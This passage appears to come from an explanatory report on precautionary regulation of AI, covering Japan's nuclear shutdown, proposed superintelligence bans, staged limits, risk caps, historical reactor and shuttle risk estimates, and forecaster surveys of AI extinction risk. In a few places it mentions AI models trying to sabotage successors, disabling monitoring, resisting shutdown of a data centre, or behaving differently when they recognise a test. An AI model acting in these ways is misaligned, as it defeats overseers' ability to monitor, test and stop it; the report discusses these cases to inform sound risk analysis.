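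Taleb and colleagues could correctly reply that a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters. By the rule of three, thirty years without a global catastrophe show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the yearly chance is below 10 percent. But the same limit applies to any new plant variety. The better argument for GM crops is that biologists understand how they work and have found no credible path from them to global ruin. A precautionary rule that also excludes that kind of evidence is a permanent ban instead of a threshold, because a developer can never satisfy it.

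### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

The clearest figures on the harm a precaution can do come from Japan. After an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, every Japanese reactor stopped within 14 months. Power companies replaced the lost output with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions.

*The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examines how higher electricity prices affected deaths in Japan's 21 largest cities after the country shut down its nuclear plants following the Fukushima accident. Prices rose at different times and by different amounts, depending partly on how much each region had relied on nuclear power. This let the researchers separate the effect of prices from that of the weather. Where electricity became more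 expensive, people used less of it, especially in winter, and more of them died during very cold weather. The researchers estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. These cities hold 28 percent of the population, and the same rate nationwide would mean more than 4,500 deaths. For comparison, the paper cites a projection of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation.

The harm may have been worse in summer. The government also asked people to save electricity, and *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that its campaigns increased deaths, particularly on extremely hot days, because people used less air conditioning. The news outlet Context reports an estimate of 7,710 early deaths a year. That number is less certain than the direction of the effect, since Neidell and colleagues found that heat had only a small influence on deaths in their data.

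The comparison between 4,500 deaths and 130 does not by itself prove that the shutdown was a mistake, because the benefit of a shutdown is the future accidents it prevents. On these figures, it would have had to prevent about 35 similar accidents in four years to save as many lives as it took. Besides the radiation deaths, Fukushima prefecture attributes more than 2,000 deaths to the disaster's aftermath, many of them among old people who had to leave hospitals and care homes. If these are included, the shutdown would have had to prevent about two such accidents. That still seems unlikely, especially as the 4,500 deaths exclude those from the summer campaigns and from air pollution caused by burning more fossil fuels.

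A short closure for inspections would have been much easier to justify than one that lasted years. The government could also have subsidised heating for old people, which would have prevented some of the deaths while the reactors stayed shut. An AI regulator who orders a pause could similarly reduce the harm it causes by exempting medical systems that hospitals already rely on.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

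In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In 2023, the institute had asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but the major companies did not pause.

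The 2025 statement is a strong version of the precautionary principle, because it puts the burden of proof on developers and calls for a complete ban until they meet it. It is also narrow, since it would leave existing AI tools in use. It would be hard to apply, mainly because nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. Regulators would need a safety margin, and a wider margin would block more useful systems.

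Draft treaties use training compute to decide which models to regulate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals whose starting thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Some would also reserve models above a higher threshold for a joint international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's proposal would ban all models above 2.5 × 10^25 operations. A proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit models that pose an "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist.

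The proposals also differ on who must prove what. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety. The researcher Luca Righetti looks for tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Today's tests suit Righetti's approach better. Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so if developers had to prove safety now, a temporary ban would have no foreseeable end. Supporters can answer that this is a reason to keep the ban, because a company that cannot show its system is safe should not build it. The strength of that answer depends on how much people would lose by waiting.

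Critics argue that a ban on superintelligence would forgo large benefits, since superintelligence might cure diseases that existing tools cannot. Supporters reply that a government can lift a ban but cannot reverse an extinction. That is a good argument for delay, although it does not help people who die in the meantime. It also gets weaker the longer the ban lasts, and the 2025 statement sets no time limit.

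The other common reply is that rivals would not stop. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Suppose a careful developer would have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one a 10 percent chance, each is equally likely to finish first, and the first to finish prevents the other from finishing. The total risk is 6 percent. It rises to 10 percent if only the careful developer stops, and falls to zero if both stop. A treaty that the careless developer might break would still reduce the risk if the chance of a breach was below 60 percent.

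The argument about rivals therefore counts against stopping alone, but not against a treaty that countries can enforce. Scholefield and colleagues note that advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain, which makes large amounts of computing power easier to detect and control than software. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review any limit on compute at least once a year. Other researchers suggest revising such limits every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead of an immediate ban. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

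## Staged and adaptive limits that do not rest on one probability

A regulator who cannot choose between releasing a powerful model and banning it can allow limited use, gather evidence, and then loosen or tighten the limit. Experts dispute the probability of disaster and may do so for years. The best rule under one estimate may be terrible under another, so supporters of staged limits look for a rule that gives tolerable results under every credible estimate and leaves room to correct mistakes. Kalra and Groves took this approach in their simulations of self-driving cars. OpenAI's leaders also proposed staged limits in November 2026.

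### Deploy, delay or ban

In the example below, an AI system is either safe or dangerous, and a regulator can allow it now, delay it for a year of testing, or ban it. The values are invented.

| Option | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Delay | 80 | −60 | 60 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If AI is safe, delay is worth 80 instead of 100, because people wait a year for the benefits. If AI is dangerous, delay is worth −60 on average. That figure could arise if testing catches 94 percent of dangerous systems, which the regulator then bans at no loss, and misses 6 percent, which do the full damage of 1,000.

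If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected values are 100 − 1,100p for deploying, 80 − 140p for delaying and 0 for banning. Deploying is best when p is below 20/960, or about 2 percent. Delaying is best from there up to 80/140, or about 57 percent, and banning is best above that.

The two groups of experts in the earlier example put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 percent and 11 percent. With these values, the first group would deploy and the second would delay. Delaying is only 19 points worse than deploying by the first group's estimate, while deploying is 86 points worse than delaying by the second group's. The groups could therefore settle on delay without agreeing on the probability.

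Two other rules need no probability. Under maximin, which the last section examined, the ban is the best option because its worst outcome is 0. Minimax regret, unlike maximin, counts lost benefits as losses. An option's regret is how far its outcome falls short of the best choice in hindsight, and the best option is the one whose largest regret is smallest. If AI proves safe, a ban has a regret of 100, because deployment would have yielded 100. If AI proves dangerous, deployment has a regret of 1,000. Delay's regrets are 20 and 60, so delay is the best option under this rule.

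However, regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose a fourth option is added, a ban combined with a crash programme to defend against AI built elsewhere. It is worth −200 if AI is safe, because the money is wasted, and 50 if AI is dangerous. The best result in the dangerous case is now 50 instead of 0, which raises delay's largest regret to 110. The original ban's largest regret is still 100, so a regulator following the rule would switch from delay to that ban. Nobody would choose the new option itself, which has a regret of 300. A company or a campaign group could therefore steer the decision by proposing an option it did not want. The regulator would have to fix the list before anyone calculated regrets.

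Minimax regret also does not use evidence about likelihood. It would lead to the same delay even if the chance of danger were one in a billion, so the regulator should first exclude far-fetched cases.

Delay ranks best in this table largely because testing catches so many dangerous systems. If testing caught fewer than 90 percent of them, delay's loss in the dangerous case would exceed 100 and minimax regret would favour the ban. The regulator therefore needs to know how much a delay would reveal or repair, but not exactly how likely the danger is.

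### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, explains why waiting can be valuable. Arrow and Fisher considered a planner who must decide whether to develop a natural area without knowing how much people will later value it. The planner can postpone development but cannot undo it. They found that an efficient policy generally restricts such development to some degree, even if the planner is not risk-averse.

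Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo and the planner can learn something in the meantime.

Suppose the chance of danger in the table above is 5 percent. Deploying is worth 45 on average and a ban is worth 0, so a regulator who had to choose permanently between them would deploy. Delay is worth 73, because the regulator can still ban the system if testing finds a fault. If testing never found anything, delay would be worth only 26, and deploying at once would be better. Delay is better than deploying at once only if testing catches more than about 38 percent of dangerous systems. A pause during which nobody does useful research therefore has no option value, however dangerous the technology is.

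The OECD also notes that the costs of a policy may themselves be irreversible, as when a company buys equipment with only one use. Deaths during a delay are irreversible too. Option value is thus a reason to choose whichever step is easier to undo, which need not be a ban. For example, releasing a closed version of a model before an open-weight one lets people use it while the developer looks for faults and can still withdraw it.

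### Adopting a technology one sector at a time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as widespread misuse, and the damage grows with its capabilities. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

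The planner learns from each year without a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a constant hazard rate λ, so each such year multiplies the odds that one is coming by e^(−λ). In the paper's example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and such a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, so λ is 0.05. A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster. Sectors where the technology could do the least damage therefore switch first.

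The example assumes that half the sectors could not switch back and that the damage in a sector would be one to five times its output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. The table applies the paper's formula to the two growth rates Acemoglu and Lensman consider for the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors using the new technology, if it grows 2.6% a year | Sectors using it, if it grows 3.8% a year |
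|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as confidence grows. After the first two decades or so, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, because its greater abilities would make a disaster more damaging. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

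Companies would adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator with detailed knowledge could tax each sector according to the harm AI might cause there. A regulator with less knowledge could keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors until enough years had passed without serious harm. For example, companies might use a new model to write advertisements years before they could use it to run a power grid.

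The 40 to 60 years to full adoption in this example are not a timetable for AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress that their inputs are uncertain. They assume that people learn at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. But early use could teach people more or raise the risk, and good safeguards against misuse could justify faster adoption. Their assumption of a constant hazard rate is also doubtful for AI, because a year without a disaster from today's models is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

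The plan also depends on a disputed starting estimate. A planner who began at 50 percent would need almost 28 quiet years to become as confident as one who began at 20 percent. Their estimates eventually converge as evidence accumulates, but they might disagree throughout the period when the decision matters most.

### Quotas for a company that knows more than its regulator

A company usually learns about its model before the regulator does, and may want to continue when society would be better off if it stopped. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask what a regulator can do about this without knowing what the company will discover, or whether it will discover anything. In their model, the company and the regulator start with the same estimate of the danger. The company then learns privately as it develops the technology, and that development can't be reversed.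 For any given estimate of the danger, the company wants to develop at least as far as the regulator does. The regulator can set any schedule of taxes or subsidies, and looks for the one that gives the best result under the worst possible pattern of learning.

Their first theorem is that a fixed fee and a hard quota achieve this. The regulator sets the quota, L, at the level of development that maximises the combined expected payoff of the company and society, given the starting estimate. The fee equals what the company would expect to gain by developing up to L. After paying it, the company may develop up to L without further charge.

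The fee and the quota serve different purposes. Below the quota, the company can respond freely to what it learns. If it finds something bad enough to make it stop, society would also want it to stop, because the company is more eager to continue than society is. A tax on each step, however, could make the company stop when continuing would be good for society. At the quota, the company must stop even if it has become more confident, because its confidence may be too weak to justify the risk to everyone else.

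For example, suppose a company would earn 10 from the next step if the technology is safe and lose 20 if it is dangerous, while society would gain 10 or lose 200. The company continues whenever it thinks the chance of danger is below 33 percent, but society benefits on average only if the chance is below about 5 percent. If encouraging tests lower the company's estimate from 30 to 20 percent, the company's expected profit is 4 and society's expected loss is 32.

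The second theorem describes the worst case when the regulator sets no quota and the company wants to go further than society would. Bad news might arrive at any time, and its continued absence keeps the company just confident enough to carry on. For some payoffs, society's expected loss then grows without limit as development continues. This is plausible for a catastrophe that gives little warning, because each quiet month makes the company more confident until the disaster happens. In the third theorem, the regulator is also learning, and the best quota rises as the regulator's own evidence of safety improves and falls as it worsens.

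A regulator should not automatically raise a company's limit just because the company reports six months without an accident. The regulator needs staff who can judge whether that period provided any evidence about the danger.

### Speed limits

In the quota model, learning comes mostly from development. People also learn by waiting, for example when a side effect takes years to appear. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. Developing a technology to learn about it may commit society to something dangerous, but waiting postpones the benefits.

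The regulator first works out how fast it would develop the technology if it controlled development directly and had only its own information. It then makes that speed the company's cap and adjusts the cap as it learns. In each period, the company may go as fast as the current cap allows, or slower. The paper's first theorem is that this adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever extra information the company has. The theorem also holds when the regulator does not know exactly how much more the company gains from success, or how much less it suffers from failure, than society does.

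The reasoning is similar to that for the quota. The cap limits a company that would otherwise go faster. A company that goes slower than the cap must have a private reason to keep its options open. It has more to gain from speed than society does, so a delay that is worthwhile for the company is at least as worthwhile for society.

The second theorem concerns whether a regulator would stick to its rules. A regulator might threaten a heavy tax next year on a company that moves too fast this year. But once the company has done so, the regulator may prefer to drop the tax, and the company can foresee this. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both provides the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it halfway through. This makes it more credible than a plan that relies on threats.

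Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the case where a dangerous technology can become safe over time, as researchers find protections or governments build institutions. Waiting then reduces the danger as well as revealing it, and the same kind of speed limit remains best.

In both papers, the limits protect a regulator who doesn't know what the company knows. If the regulator's own starting estimate is wrong, the quota or speed limit will be wrong too. A regulator who began with a 0.12 percent chance of catastrophe would allow much faster development than one who began with 11 percent, and the theorems would support both. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should choose them and how to enforce them. Still, their results are useful to a regulator who has to choose a form of limit before the dispute over the numbers ends.

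### A monthly cap on existential risk

One recent proposal would limit the risk itself. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways for the US government to slow the development of frontier AI. The group, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, would start with simple rules and move to harder ones:

- A temporary pause on improving frontier models, during which companies could use all their computing power to serve customers.
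- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish.
- A limit on the models that companies use for AI research, which might have to be at least nine months old. The group treats this as an alternative to minimum shares.
- A cap on the existential risk that each company creates, for example 1 percent per month.

The group considers the cap the best rule if a government can carry it out well. The other rules slow every company equally, while a cap rewards a company for working more safely. A developer could meet the cap by using a less efficient but more transparent design, or by withdrawing a model caught trying to sabotage its successor. It could move faster when the evidence of safety was strong.

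To apply the cap, the government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each assessor would estimate the extinction risk from the company's work over a coming period, because measuring it after the event would be too late. The government would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. The rule draws on several probabilities, but the final figure still depends on the weights, as it did with the two groups of experts.

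The 1 percent figure comes from an example in which, without limits, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every mental task. The group puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that period at 75 percent. It thinks the United States could reduce this to about 40 percent with the cap and good safety work, and still stay ahead of China. A 40 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Dividing that among three companies and 18 months gives 0.95 percent per company per month, or roughly 1 percent.

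But if the cap slowed development, the period would last longer. Over 30 months, each company could average only about 0.57 percent a month to keep the total risk at the same 40 percent. If three companies stayed at 1 percent a month for all 30 months, the total risk would be about 60 percent.

If three companies operate at the cap for even one year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over those 36 company-months is 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30 percent. A fourth company would raise it to 38 percent without anyone breaking the rule. Like a limit on marginal risk, a cap per company does not control the total, so the regulator would also need a cap for the whole industry.

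The AI Futures Project calls its threshold, a 40 percent chance that people lose control of their future, "enormously high" and compares it with the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic aircraft failures. It chose the figure by asking how far the United States could reduce the risk alone without losing its lead, and would relax the cap if China sped up. The figure is therefore an estimate of what is achievable in a race, not a judgment that people should accept that much risk.

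The authors, who say they spent most of a week on the proposals, have other doubts. Even a 1 percent cap might be extremely difficult to meet when models improve very quickly. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. Under a monthly cap, companies might also have too little reason to fund safety research that takes years. Takeover is also hard to define. If it means a billion deaths, governments would notice too late to act, but an earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to shut down a data centre, is vaguer and harder to agree on.

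These are good reasons to begin with rules that are easier to audit, as the group recommends. An auditor can check how much computing power a company uses for its customers without estimating the chance of extinction. But such a rule might slow development without making it much safer.

### Whether a risk ceiling and a deadline can both hold

The proposal is meant to limit both the danger and the delay. By its estimate, China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so the United States could lose roughly that much time without falling behind. Whether a year is enough depends on how much safety research can achieve in that time, which nobody has measured.

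The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a model to test whether the two promises are compatible. An AI developer divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models, and safety research. The hazard per month is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the danger of operating the current model, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Slower development reduces the second danger each month but leaves people exposed to the first for longer, so it helps only if researchers use the time well.

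Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's figures for development at full speed, which are 18 months and a 75 percent risk. The ceiling on total hazard is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. No stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, so the developer has at most 30 months in all.

By the end of that period, operating the final model without any safety knowledge would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes into safety research, so the total is about 17 months. If productivity is below 57 percent of that level, the work takes more than 30 months, and no rule can keep both promises.

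A developer also needs some computing power to build the stronger models, so 0.57 may not be enough. Gan shows that 0.69 is enough under a plan called learn-then-replay. For the first year, the developer stops advancing its models and puts everything into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. In the model, available computing power doubles every six months, so work that would have taken half of it takes an eighth a year later, and the rest can go to safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed under the assumed productivity.

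In exchange for this safety, customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator can be confident that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, a less restrictive plan will do, in which the developer spends only seven and a half months on safety research alone and then gives customers 39 percent of its computing power.

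| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for (1 = Gan's assumption) | Can both promises hold? | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | | |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | | |
| 0.69 | Yes, with learn-then-replay | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with a cheaper version | 8% | 4.1% |

The five-year figures make the sacrifice look small because AI services become much more valuable later in the period. Over the first two years, customers lose all the value of these services under the first plan and about half under the second. A company would struggle to survive 30 months without customers, but Gan assumes that the developer follows the rule.

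If safety research is less productive than expected, either the schedule slips or the risk rises. In Gan's simulations, a developer that keeps to the ceiling falls 25 months behind if the research is half as productive as expected, and 52 months behind if it is a quarter as productive. Minimum shares of computing power instead fix the dates and let the risk vary. If safety research achieved nothing, such shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for more months.

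The timing of a pause also matters. At full speed, three quarters of the risk comes in the last three months, when the models are most capable. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 60 percentage points in the main case, because the early model is fairly safe to keep running and the knowledge gained makes every later model safer. A pause that begins near the end can raise the risk. If stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date, it is better to wait about nine months before pausing, but a developer that waits may exceed the ceiling before the pause begins.

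The ceiling alone does not guarantee a low total risk, since a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the assumed risk at full speed. The simulated risk is much lower only because the hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. Gan notes that a cap on cumulative hazard would limit the total directly. To hold the total to 8 percent over 30 months, three companies could each create an average risk of only about 0.09 percent a month, less than a tenth of the AI Futures Project's figure.

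All these percentages depend on what Gan calls "judgments, not estimates". To set the productivity of safety research, Gan took the AI Futures Project's guess that its regime would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, treated the regime as a one-year pause, and calculated how productive research would have to be to achieve that cut. If the same pause would cut the risk only to 60 percent, Gan's equations imply that research is less than half as productive as assumed, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A regulator who adopts both should therefore state in advance which one it will relax if they conflict.

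## How well the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

Gan's percentages start from a guess about how likely an AI takeover is. Fixed limits, cost-benefit analysis and risk caps have the same weakness, because each compares an estimate with a standard and is only as reliable as that estimate. Engineers published probabilities of disaster for reactors and spacecraft before the disasters happened, so we can check how accurate such estimates have been.

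### Reactors and the space shuttle

The US Atomic Energy Commission at first relied on a poll of experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission estimated the probability of the worst reactor accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a team of about 60 people spent three years calculating the risk from a nuclear plant by working out how its parts could fail. They drew event trees, which start with a failure such as a burst pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. They also drew fault trees, which work backwards from a failed system to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could have caused it. Multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding up the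 paths gave one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The study said the true figure could be five times higher or lower, and left society at large to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared such calculations with the accidents that occurred. It counted three to five accidents with core damage in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, depending on whether the three damaged reactors at Fukushima count as one accident or three. The 1975 figure implies only 0.5 to 0.75 accidents, and if it were right, the chance of three or more would be 1 to 4 percent. The top of the 1975 study's error range implies 2.5 to 3.75, which fits the record well. The comparison is rough, because the 1975 study covered American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl had a different design.

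Predictions of the largest accidents were much less accurate. From a database of 99 nuclear accidents and incidents, Sornette and his co-authors concluded that losses above $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the calculations implied. Analysts had mostly modelled one reactor at a time and neglected failures that spread, but at Fukushima a single tsunami disabled several reactors. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that studies have almost universally found that such calculations underestimate accident risk.

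The 1975 study was still useful, though its engineers were better at finding weak points than at calculating the total risk. An outside review praised its method but criticized some of its calculations and the "soothing tones" of its summary. The NRC disowned the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The study had named small leaks and operator error as major causes of meltdowns, and both played a part in the accident. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by the NRC's historian, credits this match with reviving the method. *WASH-1400* (1981), an industry analysis, defended the study's error ranges, saying they were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily by much.

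Estimates for the space shuttle differed far more. After Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one every 68 missions. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

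Data supported the engineers' figure. About 1 in 25 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed (121 of nearly 2,900), and a safety officer thought that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that a crewed vehicle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", which assumed the required reliability instead of measuring it.

Managers also misread warnings. Hot gas had eroded rubber seals on earlier flights, but only to a third of the depth that made a seal fail in a test, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. An AI company would make the same mistake if it caught a model trying to disable monitoring and counted the failed attempt as evidence of safety.

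### The chance that the calculation is wrong

The possibility of a mistake in a safety proof, which swamped the extinction limits discussed earlier, affects any very small estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a company calculates that its model has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Reviewers think there is a 5 percent chance that the analysis contains a serious error, and that the danger would then be 1 in 1,000. The first term is about 0.00000095 and the second is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. The total is about 1 in 20,000, some 50 times the company's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

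Serious errors in scientific work are common enough to matter when estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In 1954, American weapons designers predicted that a nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

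A particle collider in New York is a closer parallel. Physicists calculated that its chance of creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The physicists had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to notice if it had not survived. The corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, so a flaw in a safety argument does not prove that there was danger.

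An error could also make the true risk lower than the estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, and it can be too low by much more. The argument may also seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and his co-authors reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to disaster, so holding on to the pencil is just as likely to cause one. Developers of advanced AI can't use this reply, because researchers have described several plausible mechanisms by which it could cause a disaster.

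If a second, independent argument also had a 5 percent chance of error, both would fail only 0.25 percent of the time, and the risk from error in the example would drop from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 400,000. But arguments for the safety of an AI model are often not independent. A capability test and a test of the model's honesty could both fail if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

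The correction matters mainly for very small numbers. If the company had calculated a 1 percent risk, the same doubts would leave the estimate at about 1 percent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of collider risks below 10^-40, a number too small for any human argument to support reliably.

### What forecasters expect

Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI takeover from the failure rates of parts, so most published figures are judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, collected some of the most careful ones in a 2022 tournament. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction, which the organisers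 defined as a population below 5,000. They also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and another estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

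| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
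| AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes either of these | 10% |

The last two rows cannot both be right. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording probably explains much of the gap. In a separate experiment by the institute, members of the public put the chance of extinction at a few percent when they answered in percentages. When they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events, the typical estimate was below one in a million.

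The tournament's organisers paid participants to persuade one another. Over four months, participants forecast alone, then in teams, and then exchanged arguments with other teams. Neither side changed the other's mind much. The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, a gap of more than 160-fold. Both groups kept roughly the same views after weeks of discussion.

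Participants in the second study also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected the most informative event to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by only about 1 percentage point. Yet the two groups largely agreed about the next thousand years, giving median probabilities of 40 and 30 percent that AI would do severe damage to humanity. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful and how well people would adapt.

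Short-term forecasts give some evidence about who understands AI better. In 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. This is a reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate of extinction risk, but not to adopt the experts' 3 percent, because predicting an AI's abilities is different from predicting how people will control it. When the institute checked the early results, it found no clear link between accuracy and views on extinction.

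Waiting will not settle the dispute either. If humanity reaches 2100 safely, that outcome will have been only 1.03 times as likely under an estimate of 0.38 percent as under one of 3 percent (0.9962 versus 0.97). More recent estimates are no easier to reconcile. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent assumes that development goes ahead without limits, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

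### Breaking a cyberattack into steps

A forecaster who says 3 percent may have trouble explaining where the number comes from. Risk modelling breaks it into smaller questions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define it as writing out the steps from a source of danger to a harm and then estimating how likely and how harmful each path is. The research group SaferAI applied the method to cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe six stages:

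1. Choose the scenarios. They settled on nine, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate these factors without AI, using crime data, past cases and expert review.
4. Choose tests that indicate how much a model could help. They used one set of hacking puzzles and one set of real software flaws.
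5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Draw random values from the experts' ranges many times and multiply the factors, which gives a spread of possible yearly losses.

Suppose 50 gangs each attack 20 small companies a year, 5 percent of attacks succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 60 gangs, 25 attacks, 7 percent and $220,000, the loss rises to about $23 million, although no factor rises by more than 40 percent. Each attack also involves several steps, such as getting into a network and then spreading through it. If an attack has ten steps, raising each step's chance of working from 80 to 90 percent raises the attack's chance of success from 11 to 35 percent.

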